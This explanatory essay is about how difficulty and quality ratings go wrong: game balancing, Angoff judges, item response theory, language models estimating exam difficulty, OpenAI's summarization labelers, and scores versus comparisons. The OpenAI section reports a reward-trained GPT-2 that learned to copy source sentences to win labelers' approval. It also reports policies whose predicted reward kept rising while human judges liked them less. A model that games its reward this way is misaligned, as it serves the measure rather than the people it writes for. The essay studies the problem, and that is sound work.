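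The scripted agents also differ from people in ways that affect difficulty. They have equal skill and play the same way every time, while people learn from the first game and change their strategy in the second. A level where two equal agents each win half their games can still be hopeless for a beginner playing against one of them. Rupp and colleagues conclude that automatic balancing saves work but that people still need to test the result. However, their questionnaire covered movement, food and water, and didn't ask about difficulty or fairness as a whole.

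### The same game for weak and strong players

A smaller study shows how much the answer depends on the player's skill. Colwell and Glavin (2018), in *Colwell's Castle Defence*, built a game in which waves of enemies attack the player and a castle gate. In the standard version, each wave has three more enemies than the last. In the adjusted version, the increase ranges from one to five, depending on how much health the player and the gate have left.

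Thirty people played both versions. The researchers then compared the eight weakest with the eight strongest, whom they chose by gaming background and results.

| Average | Weak, standard game | Weak, adjusted game | Strong, standard game | Strong, adjusted game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Level reached | 3.2 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Minutes per game | 3.5 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
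| Enjoyment (1–10) | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 8.3 |

The standard game was hard for one group and easy for the other, but pooling their ratings gives an average of about 3, which suggests medium difficulty.

In the adjusted game, the two groups gave similar ratings even though the program sent more enemies at the strong players. A designer who wants every player to feel moderately challenged can use these ratings as they are. But a model trained on them to predict how demanding a version of the game is would learn almost nothing about the effect of the number of enemies, because the adjustment hid that effect.

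Everyone played the standard game first, so practice may have made the adjusted game feel easier to the weak players, but it can't explain why the strong players found it harder. The groups were also chosen partly by their results, so both would probably have moved towards the average on a second try even without the adjustment.

### Expert judges and the borderline candidate

Exam boards have long asked experts to estimate difficulty for somebody else. In the Angoff procedure, named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971, a panel of judges sets the pass mark as follows:

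1. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
2. For each question, every judge estimates how many out of 100 borderline candidates would answer correctly.
3. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. The total is the pass mark.
4. In many versions, the judges then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates performed, and revise.

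Suppose an exam has three questions with average estimates of 90%, 60% and 30%, so the pass mark is 1.8 out of 3. If the judges picture a somewhat stronger candidate and raise every estimate by ten percentage points, the pass mark becomes 2.1. On an exam of 100 questions, the same mistake would raise the pass mark by ten marks.

Another error does less harm to the procedure. Suppose 90% of borderline candidates would answer one question correctly and 30% another, but the judges estimate 70% and 50%. The pass mark is still right because the two mistakes cancel out. They would not cancel out in a dataset of difficulty labels, since a model trained on it learns from each question's label separately.

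Judges struggle to estimate difficulty even when they know the candidates. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), Impara and Plake asked 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on each question of a science test. The teachers' predictions were more accurate for their students as a whole than for the borderline students, on whom the procedure depends, but they weren't very accurate for either group.

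Real results can correct such mistakes, but judges may rely on them too much. Clauser, Mee and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* by showing judges for a medical licensing exam genuine results for some questions and altered results for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases. If they had been combining the results with their own knowledge of the questions, they should have changed their estimates less when the results were altered. Their revised estimates may therefore agree closely with the data, and with one another, without adding much independent judgement.

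### Estimating difficulty from solvers' results

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, replaces opinions with results. It estimates the ability of each solver and the difficulty of each question together, from a table of who answered what correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − θ))

where θ is the solver's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a solver and a question as the two competitors. (Extended versions include a term for a rater's severity.)

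Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, fitted this model to answers from 35 language models on 2,000 mathematics problems. On their scale, Mistral-7B had an ability of about −3.4, GPT-4o −0.1 and QwQ-32B 2.8. For a problem with a difficulty of 0.6, the formula predicts success rates of 2%, 32% and 90%, respectively. The same difficulty value therefore predicts a different success rate for each solver.

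The same calculation helps in interpreting the data that Angoff judges see, which often describe all candidates, not just borderline ones. Suppose a typical candidate has an ability of 1 and a borderline one has −0.5. On a question with a difficulty of 0, about 73% of typical candidates will succeed but only 38% of borderline ones. A judge who uses 73% as the estimate for borderline candidates sets the standard far too high.

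Item response theory is most useful when different solvers attempt different questions. If solvers with an ability of 2 attempt a question with a difficulty of 1, about 73% will succeed. If solvers with an ability of −1 attempt an easier question, with a difficulty of 0, only about 27% will. The raw pass rates therefore make the harder question look easier, just as pooling scores from lenient and strict raters can put items in the wrong order. The model can correct this if some solvers attempt both questions, or if both groups attempt some of the same questions. When every solver attempts every question, the Rasch estimate of a question's difficulty depends only on how many solvers got it right, so it ranks the questions the same way as the failure rate.

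The model also assumes that all solvers share one order of difficulty. If question A has a higher d than question B, then A is harder for everyone. That may be a fair approximation among students who took the same course, but it is much less plausible for a group that mixes students and language models.

### Mathematics problems for people and for models

Li, Xu and colleagues compared their models' results with the difficulty labels supplied with the problems. The labels use a scale that people developed for mathematics competitions, but language models appear to have assigned the ratings to individual problems. The labels are therefore estimates of how hard the problems are for people, rather than measurements of how often people failed them.

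The rank correlation between these labels and the models' error rates was 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Estimating difficulty with the Rasch model gave almost the same figure, as expected when every model attempts every problem. Even when results were averaged over all the problems at each level, the models did worse on the higher-labelled of two randomly picked levels only about three times in four.

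When developers choose training problems, it matters whom the problems are difficult for. In a common training method, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, four attempts will all have the same result about 81% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. At a success rate of 50%, this happens only 12.5% of the time. A developer who picks problems labeled "hard" may still get many that the model nearly always solves or never solves.

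*RIDE* also shows that a system can learn to write problems that models fail more often when its designers define difficulty by models' failures. It used the Rasch estimates to train a program that predicts which of two problems is harder for language models, then rewarded another model for rewriting problems into versions that this program considered harder. Across 26 models, accuracy on the rewritten competition problems fell by an average of about 22% relative to the originals.

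Some of that difficulty may be specific to language models. When the researchers looked only at changes that didn't affect the required reasoning, such as new wording, accuracy on the easiest problems still fell from 80% to 69%. They take this as evidence that the models are fragile, since people would presumably find the changed problems just as easy. But they didn't test any people, and the changes they counted included added distractions and different numbers, which could cause a student to make mistakes too.

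A high failure rate can also mean that the problem is broken. A question with a wrong official answer looks very difficult because good solvers fail it too. The researchers included a reward for correctness to discourage flawed problems, but GPT-5 accepted only 42.5% of the finished model's rewrites when it checked them. Designers who measure difficulty by failure rate will select for flawed problems unless they check the problems first.

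### Language models as judges of students' difficulty

Testing new exam questions on students is slow and expensive, so exam boards would like language models to estimate how difficult the questions are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from a US medical licensing exam (USMLE), a Cambridge English test, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models saw the correct answers and estimated how difficult each question was. The researchers compared these estimates with difficulty values from real students, more than 300 of them for each medical question.

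The average rank correlation between the models' difficulty estimates and the students' results was 0.28. It was highest for SAT mathematics, at 0.41, and only 0.13 for the medical exam. More capable models weren't reliably better judges. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. The stronger models tended to underestimate difficulty, and their estimates agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so agreement among them, as among human raters, didn't indicate accuracy.

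The models' own failures were an even worse guide to what students found difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the 21 models' answers, and on every exam the resulting difficulties correlated below 0.4 with the students' results. On the medical exam, 76% of all questions could be solved by at least 90% of the models, as could 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. When nearly every model succeeds, failure rates can't distinguish a question that is moderately hard for students from one that is very hard.

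Newer models do better. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to estimate the difficulty of 201 of the same medical questions and 158 from a licensing exam for physician assistants (PANCE). Its rank correlations were 0.44 and 0.49. The best system in a 2024 competition on the medical questions reached about 0.25, even though its developers had trained it for the task. A ranking with a correlation of 0.49 is useful as a first guess but still puts many questions far from their proper place.

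Models also made large errors in judging how difficult the questions were overall. Xiong and colleagues asked for percentiles, which should average about 50, but GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged 19 on the first exam and 12 on the second. It underestimated the difficulty, like a teacher who has forgotten what it was like not to know the subject. For example, one question asks which condition rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body. A candidate who has never learned this connection can't easily work it out from the case, but a language model may recall it.

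### Which remedies help

Naming the reference solver takes little effort, and without it raters may be answering different questions. But naming the solver doesn't give raters an accurate picture of that solver. The teachers knew their borderline students personally and still predicted their performance poorly. When Li, Chen and colleagues asked models to take the view of a weak, average or strong student, the estimates sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Asking models to answer as a weak student barely changed their accuracy, with GPT-5's going from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical exam.

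Averaging a model's estimates across the imagined students raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5. The researchers think this gain came mostly from averaging out noise and doesn't show that the models had successfully imagined a student. Averaging repeated estimates made without an imagined student would have tested that explanation.

Performance data help more with the level and spread of estimates than with their order. Xiong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions with their real difficulty and had it write guidelines for judging new ones. With the guidelines, its estimates covered more of the scale and agreed better with the correct fifth of the difficulty range; the agreement score rose from 0.20 to 0.33 on one exam and from 0.16 to 0.25 on the other. But its rank correlations fell slightly on both exams, as did those of the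 four other commercial models, so the calibration didn't help designers who need to know which questions are harder.

Pairwise judgements remove errors in the overall level of a rater's difficulty estimates, just as they remove differences in severity, but they don't establish which students raters should have in mind. A rater who imagines a well-read but slow student may consider a long calculation harder than an obscure fact, while one who imagines a quick student with gaps in their knowledge may say the opposite. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, seven freely available models correctly identified the harder of two questions 52% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also changed their answers in 15% to 37% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the questions.

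Comparing questions directly was not clearly more accurate than scoring them one at a time. Gemma 4, the best of the seven models, had rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.40 when it scored questions individually. If the values follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to ordering about 61% and 64% of random pairs correctly. In direct comparisons, it ordered 64% and 63% correctly. This is only a rough check because the researchers didn't choose the pairs at random, but it suggests that the models' main problem was their knowledge of the candidates rather than their use of the scale.

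Measuring difficulty from solvers' results is the strongest remedy when the solvers are the ones the designers care about. For an exam, designers can test at least a sample of the questions on students. For a training set, the developer can run the model on the problems, which is often cheaper than asking people and measures difficulty for the model itself. Results can also help predict difficulty for individuals, as Kristensen and colleagues show. Using data from over 700,000 players of Lily's Garden, they predicted how many attempts a player would need at a new level from that player's earlier attempts and other players' results. This worked better than using the average for the level.

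Even estimates of a person's skill may be more reliable when they come from behaviour. In *Beyond Asking*, Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026) found that game levels based on how people had played scored higher than levels based on a questionnaire, but their pilot had only 12 players, too few to be conclusive.

Designers still need opinions when a question is new, or when they want to know how a task feels. Otherwise, they should record the solver along with the difficulty, including the version if the solver is a model. A problem that a model fails half the time today may be too easy for it to learn from after another week of training.

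## OpenAI's summarization labelers: a mismatch found in 2019 and reduced in 2020

In 2019, a team at OpenAI found that ratings of summaries can go wrong in the same way as ratings of difficulty. The team asked raters, whom OpenAI calls labelers, to pick the best summary of a text, but the labelers had a different idea of "best" than the team did. In 2020, the team tried again and instructed and supervised its labelers much more closely.

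### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human choices. Labelers supplied by a company called Scale AI read a Reddit post or a news article with four summaries and picked the best one. Showing four summaries instead of two made better use of the time a labeler spent reading the text. The reward model used an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing summary 1 is

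exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + exp(R₃) + exp(R₄))

If four summaries have equal rewards, each has a 25% chance of being chosen, and raising one summary's reward by one unit increases its chance to 48%. The researchers collected about 60,000 choices for each kind of text and kept collecting them as the model trained.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole, before training on labelers' choices | 4% | 8% |
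| Sentences copied whole, after training | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries after training | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Cases in which labelers preferred the trained model to a human-written summary | 96% | 84% |

The researchers called the trained models "smart copiers". When summarizing news, the model copied the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a tag such as "Winner:". GPT-2 already tended to skip such openings before this training, so the labelers may not have taught the model to do so.

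The instructions told labelers that a summary is bad if it includes information that doesn't appear in the text, but they didn't mention copying sentences from the text. Before training, GPT-2's summaries usually included made-up information, while a copied sentence was nearly always true. Labelers who followed the instructions would often have picked the summary with the copied sentence, which raised the reward for copying.

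This explains why copies beat the model's other attempts, but not why they beat summaries written by people. Labelers even preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary, in 97% of cases for Reddit and 89% for news. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's 2019 post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They concluded that labelers wanted to work quickly and were following the rule of thumb "if the summary copies, then select it."

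The researchers inferred this rule from the choices and did not report testing it, for example by timing labelers or asking for their reasons. If they were right, the labelers were answering a different question than the researchers intended. Neither comparisons nor extra labelers can correct that, and each preference in the table already came from a majority vote of three.

### Quality checks that missed the problem

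The researchers had checked how often two people chose the same option out of four, where random guessing would produce 25% agreement. According to the paper's main text, researchers agreed with labelers 38% of the time on a separate task about cheerful writing and 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. In a more detailed appendix table, those two figures are for agreement between pairs of labelers, and researchers agreed with labelers 44% of the time on cheerful writing and 38% on summaries. Pairs of researchers agreed 62% of the time on cheerful writing and 61% on summaries.

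Both versions show that the researchers agreed with one another much more than with the labelers. If the table is right, labelers also agreed about summaries more often with one another (46%) than with the researchers (38%). This pattern would appear if the labelers shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the gap is not much larger than the margin of error.

Scale's quality control may have made the mismatch harder to see. The company taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected examples on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these examples into the work of a larger group of freelancers and removed freelancers whose answers often differed. If the trusted labelers favoured copied sentences, freelancers who did the same would have been more likely to be kept on. Scale sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own, but only on a few examples.

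The checks were harder because the model was learning continuously, so the researchers needed new labels within about half an hour. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's choices.

In an earlier version of the project, labelers gave scores from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues report that these scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output. Listeners similarly judge a voice by the other voices in a test. Having labelers choose among four summaries avoided that drift.

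### The labeler programme of 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to bring labelers closer to the researchers' own judgement. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the paper, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, however many summaries they judged. The procedure became stricter during the project, but in general it worked as follows:

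1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed their disagreements. Only then did they write instructions for a larger group.
2. New labelers did paid practice on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
3. The researchers kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
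4. In the main task, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale that also recorded how confident they were.
5. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a pool that other labelers also judged. The researchers could measure agreement on these and show labelers where they had differed.
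6. The researchers occasionally did the task again to measure their agreement with each labeler. They dismissed the lowest performers.

Throughout the project, labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and discuss disagreements in video calls. The researchers also stopped collecting labels continuously. Instead, they sent labelers large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the work.

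The new instructions defined a good summary more fully, asking whether it represented the post well, whether it was clear, accurate and concise, and whether it matched the post's purpose and style. Representing the post came first and accuracy third in a rough order of importance. A copied sentence can be accurate and still leave out the point of a post. Step 4 also made the suspected shortcut less useful, because a labeler can't explain what a summary means just by checking whether its words appear in the source.

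The instructions gave no formula for weighing one quality against another. They told labelers they would learn this through practice and feedback, so the examples were part of the definition. In a separate task, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities, using written descriptions of scores 1, 4 and 7. Researchers reanalysed these scores in 2026 to account for differences between labelers.

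Stiennon and colleagues also worried that labelers' standards might drift over months of work. In most batches they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model. A change in labelers' preference between these two sources would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant. Designers can add this check to almost any long project with little extra work, but it detects only changes that affect the chosen pair, and it can't show whether the original standard was right.

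### How far the labelers moved

In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because people now chose between two summaries and guessing would give 50%. One rough adjustment is to calculate how much of the possible improvement over guessing each pair of people achieved:

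(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Reddit summaries | Options | Agreement | Share of possible improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and labeler, 2019 (appendix) | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Researcher and labeler, 2019 (main text) | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Two researchers, 2019 | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Researcher and labeler, 2020 | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| Two researchers, 2020 | 2 | 73% | 46% |

On this measure, agreement between researchers hardly changed, while agreement between researchers and labelers at least nearly doubled. This is consistent with labelers having moved closer to the researchers' standard. But the adjustment corrects only for the number of options. It doesn't account for the summaries coming from different models, or for the 2020 figures leaving out comparisons on which someone was undecided.

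The difference between the labelers' 77% agreement with researchers and the researchers' agreement with each other could easily be chance, since the margins of error were 2 and 4 percentage points. It is therefore not good evidence that labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other. Across the data that trained the reward model, estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

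In 2019, labelers overwhelmingly preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying performed poorly on Reddit posts in their 2020 evaluations. This is also good evidence that the labelers' standard had changed, although the researchers had removed very short and very long human summaries from the dataset, which may have made the remaining ones harder to beat.

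On news articles, the labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. This time the researchers examined 143 comparisons and found 20 in which labelers had scored the copied opening at least three points higher on the seven-point scale. In 13 of those, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries came from highlights on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The copied openings were also longer, which explained another part of the preference.

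The researchers decided that these labelers' judgements were reasonable. The 2019 labelers may therefore have had better reasons for their choices on news than the researchers recognized. When raters and designers disagree, the designers may not have looked closely enough.

The final models copied much less, but better labelers may not be the reason. In 2020 the researchers started from models already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They had tried the same starting point in 2019, and after training on the old labelers' choices, that model copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. The 2019 labelers preferred the model that copied freely to this one in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on news.

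The 2020 models were also up to about nine times larger, and several details of the training algorithm had changed. Nobody ran the new models with the old labelers, or gave one group of labelers the instructions without the practice and feedback. The results therefore support the programme as a whole, but they can't show which parts were worth the thousands of hours of labelers' time it took.

### What agreement with researchers proves

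High agreement shows that labelers can reproduce the researchers' choices on the kind of summaries tested, but not that the programme taught them to, because the researchers also selected people who agreed with them. For example, hiring 100 people and keeping the 50 who agree most will raise average agreement even if nobody learns anything.

Pooling labelers' votes helps to distinguish careless mistakes from a different standard, because careless mistakes tend to cancel out. In 2020, single labelers matched the researchers about 78% of the time on one group of summaries, and groups of at least three matched them 84% of the time. In the training data, pooling three labelers' votes raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore noise. Leaving out labelers with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model, perhaps because their choices, though noisy, still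 contained useful information.

The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, but reached about 95% on cases they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice errors they had missed, such as a summary that confuses two people. If so, much of the original disagreement came from oversights rather than differences in taste. But some may have given in to a confident colleague, so the 95% doesn't measure how reliably they judge alone.

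The researchers could have tested which happened by splitting into two groups that discussed the same summaries separately. If discussion uncovers real mistakes, the two groups should reach similar answers. If it mainly produces conformity, people will agree within each group, but the groups may still differ.

Perfect agreement between labelers and researchers would not show that the researchers' standard was a good one. The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models wrote summaries close to the maximum length. Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues call the balance between brevity and coverage an arbitrary decision, and a team that valued brevity more would have wanted different labels.

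The reward model can also fail to capture some of what careful labelers know. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. As the researchers trained policies harder against an earlier reward model, labelers eventually liked the results less, even though the predicted reward kept rising.

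Agreement with the designers' labels is a suitable test when raters are meant to extend the designers' own judgement. Coyne argues that it is the wrong test when raters are supposed to represent a population whose members disagree, and that even agreement between raters is the wrong test then. OpenAI's researchers accepted a similar limit in 2020. They wrote that their own labels are probably not an appropriate standard where people differ over what a model should do, and that people from affected groups should help define good behaviour.

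### Writing and testing guidelines in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects still use many of the same steps. About 40% of the annotators for PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, came from inside the project and the rest from outside. All of them completed a calibration phase before the main work, with individual reports and group meetings to align their readings of the guidelines (*PLLuM*, 2025).

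Labeling guidelines now usually go through several drafts. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a common cycle in which several people label the same documents, compare their answers and revise unclear rules. It recommends improving the guidelines rather than retraining newcomers who later fail to match the reference labels. The paper applies the same cycle to language models that do the labeling.

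Annotators who revise a guideline until they agree may come to share habits that the text doesn't explain. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, therefore checked its finished guideline with two new annotators. On 30 conversations, their agreement was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The guideline evidently worked for other people, though their agreement doesn't prove that they read it as its writers intended.

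*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether AI advice stops serving the user's goal, provides a more direct check. Two raters without special training scored 191 answers after studying worked examples and passing a comprehension check. Their average scores agreed with an author's at 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 on the three scales. Strangers can apply the designers' standard if the rules are clear enough. But two raters are a small sample, and even experts can disagree despite a rubric, as psychiatrists did when they rated answers about mental health.

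The order of the steps also matters. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts label items independently before discussing them, and later revisit only selected disagreements. The independent labels record what people thought before their colleagues influenced them, which a figure like OpenAI's 95% can't show.

Many developers test raters before hiring them. Coyne notes that for InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off. Candidates for the image-preference project in *HPSv3* (2025) had to match at least 16 of 20 choices from a set that professional artists had labeled. A test of 20 items excludes nearly everyone who guesses, since a guesser has a 0.6% chance of passing, but it is poor at separating fairly good raters from very good ones. A candidate who would match 80% of the full set fails about 37% of the time, and one who would match only 70%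 passes about 24% of the time.

A rater can also learn what the designers mean by each quality without adopting their preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a project on AI-written research reports, aimed for this. Its 16 annotators practised on 20 pairs whose correct answers the researchers had settled after long discussion. The practice was meant to align their understanding of four qualities, and the guidelines deliberately let each annotator decide how much each quality mattered. Examples alone can't easily do this, because a rater who sees a thorough but messy report beat a tidy but shallow one also learns how to trade one quality against another.

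Projects that want to preserve differences of opinion can check annotators' effort instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests during training, and a group could start the main task only after passing at least 85% of them. The researchers later asked for a written reason for 28% of choices and removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed checks. Written reasons might have exposed the copying shortcut in 2019, when labelers only had to click on a summary.

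Direct evidence that guidelines improve a reward model is still scarce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of collecting human choices. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and two replies raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also received guidelines and a description of the task, including how subjective it was and what a good answer needed. The same annotators worked under all the conditions on different but similar data, so differences between people can't explain the result. But the separate effect of the guidelines is unknown because annotators received them together with the task description.

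Like OpenAI, Google disclosed little about its raters in its early Gemini reports. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found no specific information in those reports about how Google trained or screened its labelers.

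## Scores against comparisons: two questions that give different answers

In its 2019 project, OpenAI replaced scores with choices between summaries because the scores drifted during training. Such a switch can change which answer is judged better, because a rater who prefers A to B might not give A the higher score. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement on the same chatbot answers and found that they often disagreed.

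### The same answers, judged alone and in pairs

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same answers as 500 pairs and chose the better answer in each pair or marked the two "equal". The researchers gave both groups the same guidelines, which were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. They then combined three people's judgements of each answer or pair. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, also did both tasks, on 42,000 pairs.

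The researchers then converted the scores into preferences. An answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and equal scores counted as a tie.

| Result for a pair | Humans | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore gave different results in 59.4% of cases for humans and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) But about three-quarters of the human disagreements involved a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

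The number of ties depends on the procedure. In the human comparisons, the researchers discouraged ties by labelling the tie button "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". With scores, two answers tied whenever their numbers matched. The researchers say they averaged three people's scores and rounded to a whole number when they measured agreement between raters. If they also did this before comparing scores, answers averaging 5.67 and 6.33 tied at 6. GPT-3.5 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed.

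Different people gave the scores and made the comparisons in this experiment, so some of the disagreement must be the ordinary kind between people. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format, they gave half a point if only one side said "equal". By that rule, a fourth rater agreed with the combined choice of three others 62.7% of the time. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63% agreement between scores and comparisons. The two thus differed about as much as one person differs from three others doing the same task. The format probably still made some difference, since pooling three raters on both sides should have removed more careless errors than pooling them on one. A second group of scorers would have shown how much difference the format made.

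Pairs with different winners in the two formats also tended to have closer scores. Their human scores differed by an average of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 for pairs with the same winner in both formats.

In a further test, the researchers had annotators score both answers side by side. When converted to preferences, these scores disagreed with the scores for single answers in 58% of cases, so the disagreement persisted even when both formats used numbers. Seeing the other answer may have changed what annotators paid attention to, although noise could again explain much of the figure.

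The raters' explanations partly show what changed. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, naming two people once each. Neither answer contained a blank. One was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a rambling story that gave away its own answer. People who scored them separately gave the short question a 4 and the story a 2, mostly citing broken rules. But two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, and one called the short question "kind of boring". The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people scored denser answers higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons. A few examples can't establish which qualities raters generally favour in each format.

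### Training in one format and testing in the other

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on comparisons from GPT-3.5. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. Judges then used either comparisons or scores to evaluate the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of instructions on which a pick beat DaVinci-003's answer, with ties counting as half.

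When people judged by comparisons, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on scores, and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points training on comparisons was ahead of training on scores.

| Experiment | Judge | Lead when judged by comparisons | Lead when judged by scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Humans | +5.9 | −0.7 |
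| Smaller reward models | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| Smaller reward models, same training formula | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca retrained on the picked answers | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, each kind of training did better when judged in its own format. A plausible reason is that a reward model learns the qualities its format brings out, and judges using that format reward the same qualities. In the third row, the researchers converted the scores to preferences and trained both reward models with the same formula, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely.

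The human evidence is weaker than the GPT-3.5 evidence. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so a lead of 0.7 points is effectively a tie. Only GPT-3.5's judgments clearly reversed, and GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training feedback, so the reward models may have learned patterns specific to its feedback in each format.

The choice of test can change the apparent size of an improvement. The reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points when people judged by comparisons, but by 4.3 points when people judged by scores. A chatbot's users usually read one answer at a time, which is closer to how the scorers worked.

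### Preference reversal

Psychologists had found a similar effect with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- **The safe bet** has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot** has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

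Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. In a pattern called preference reversal, 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Random error can't explain the reversals, because they went almost entirely in one direction. In 42.5% of cases a student chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while the opposite happened in only 3.1%. The students also reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent. The effect was weaker but still present when 14 students received careful instructions and played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

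Bansal and colleagues' table can't show such a pattern, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels. To look for one, researchers would have to label the answers by some quality, such as accuracy or liveliness, and check whether answers with that quality consistently do better in one format than the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by anchoring. People who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, so the $16 prize has the most influence on their price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. This explanation doesn't fully apply to chatbot ratings, because a score from 1 to 7 isn't a sum of money. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work, ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mainly on the probabilities, as choices did, and only prices depended mainly on the prize.

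Hsee (1996) offers a closer parallel in *The evaluability hypothesis*, which asked people to value second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both valued the larger one more. A torn cover looks bad on its own, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number means little to them until a second dictionary provides a reference point.

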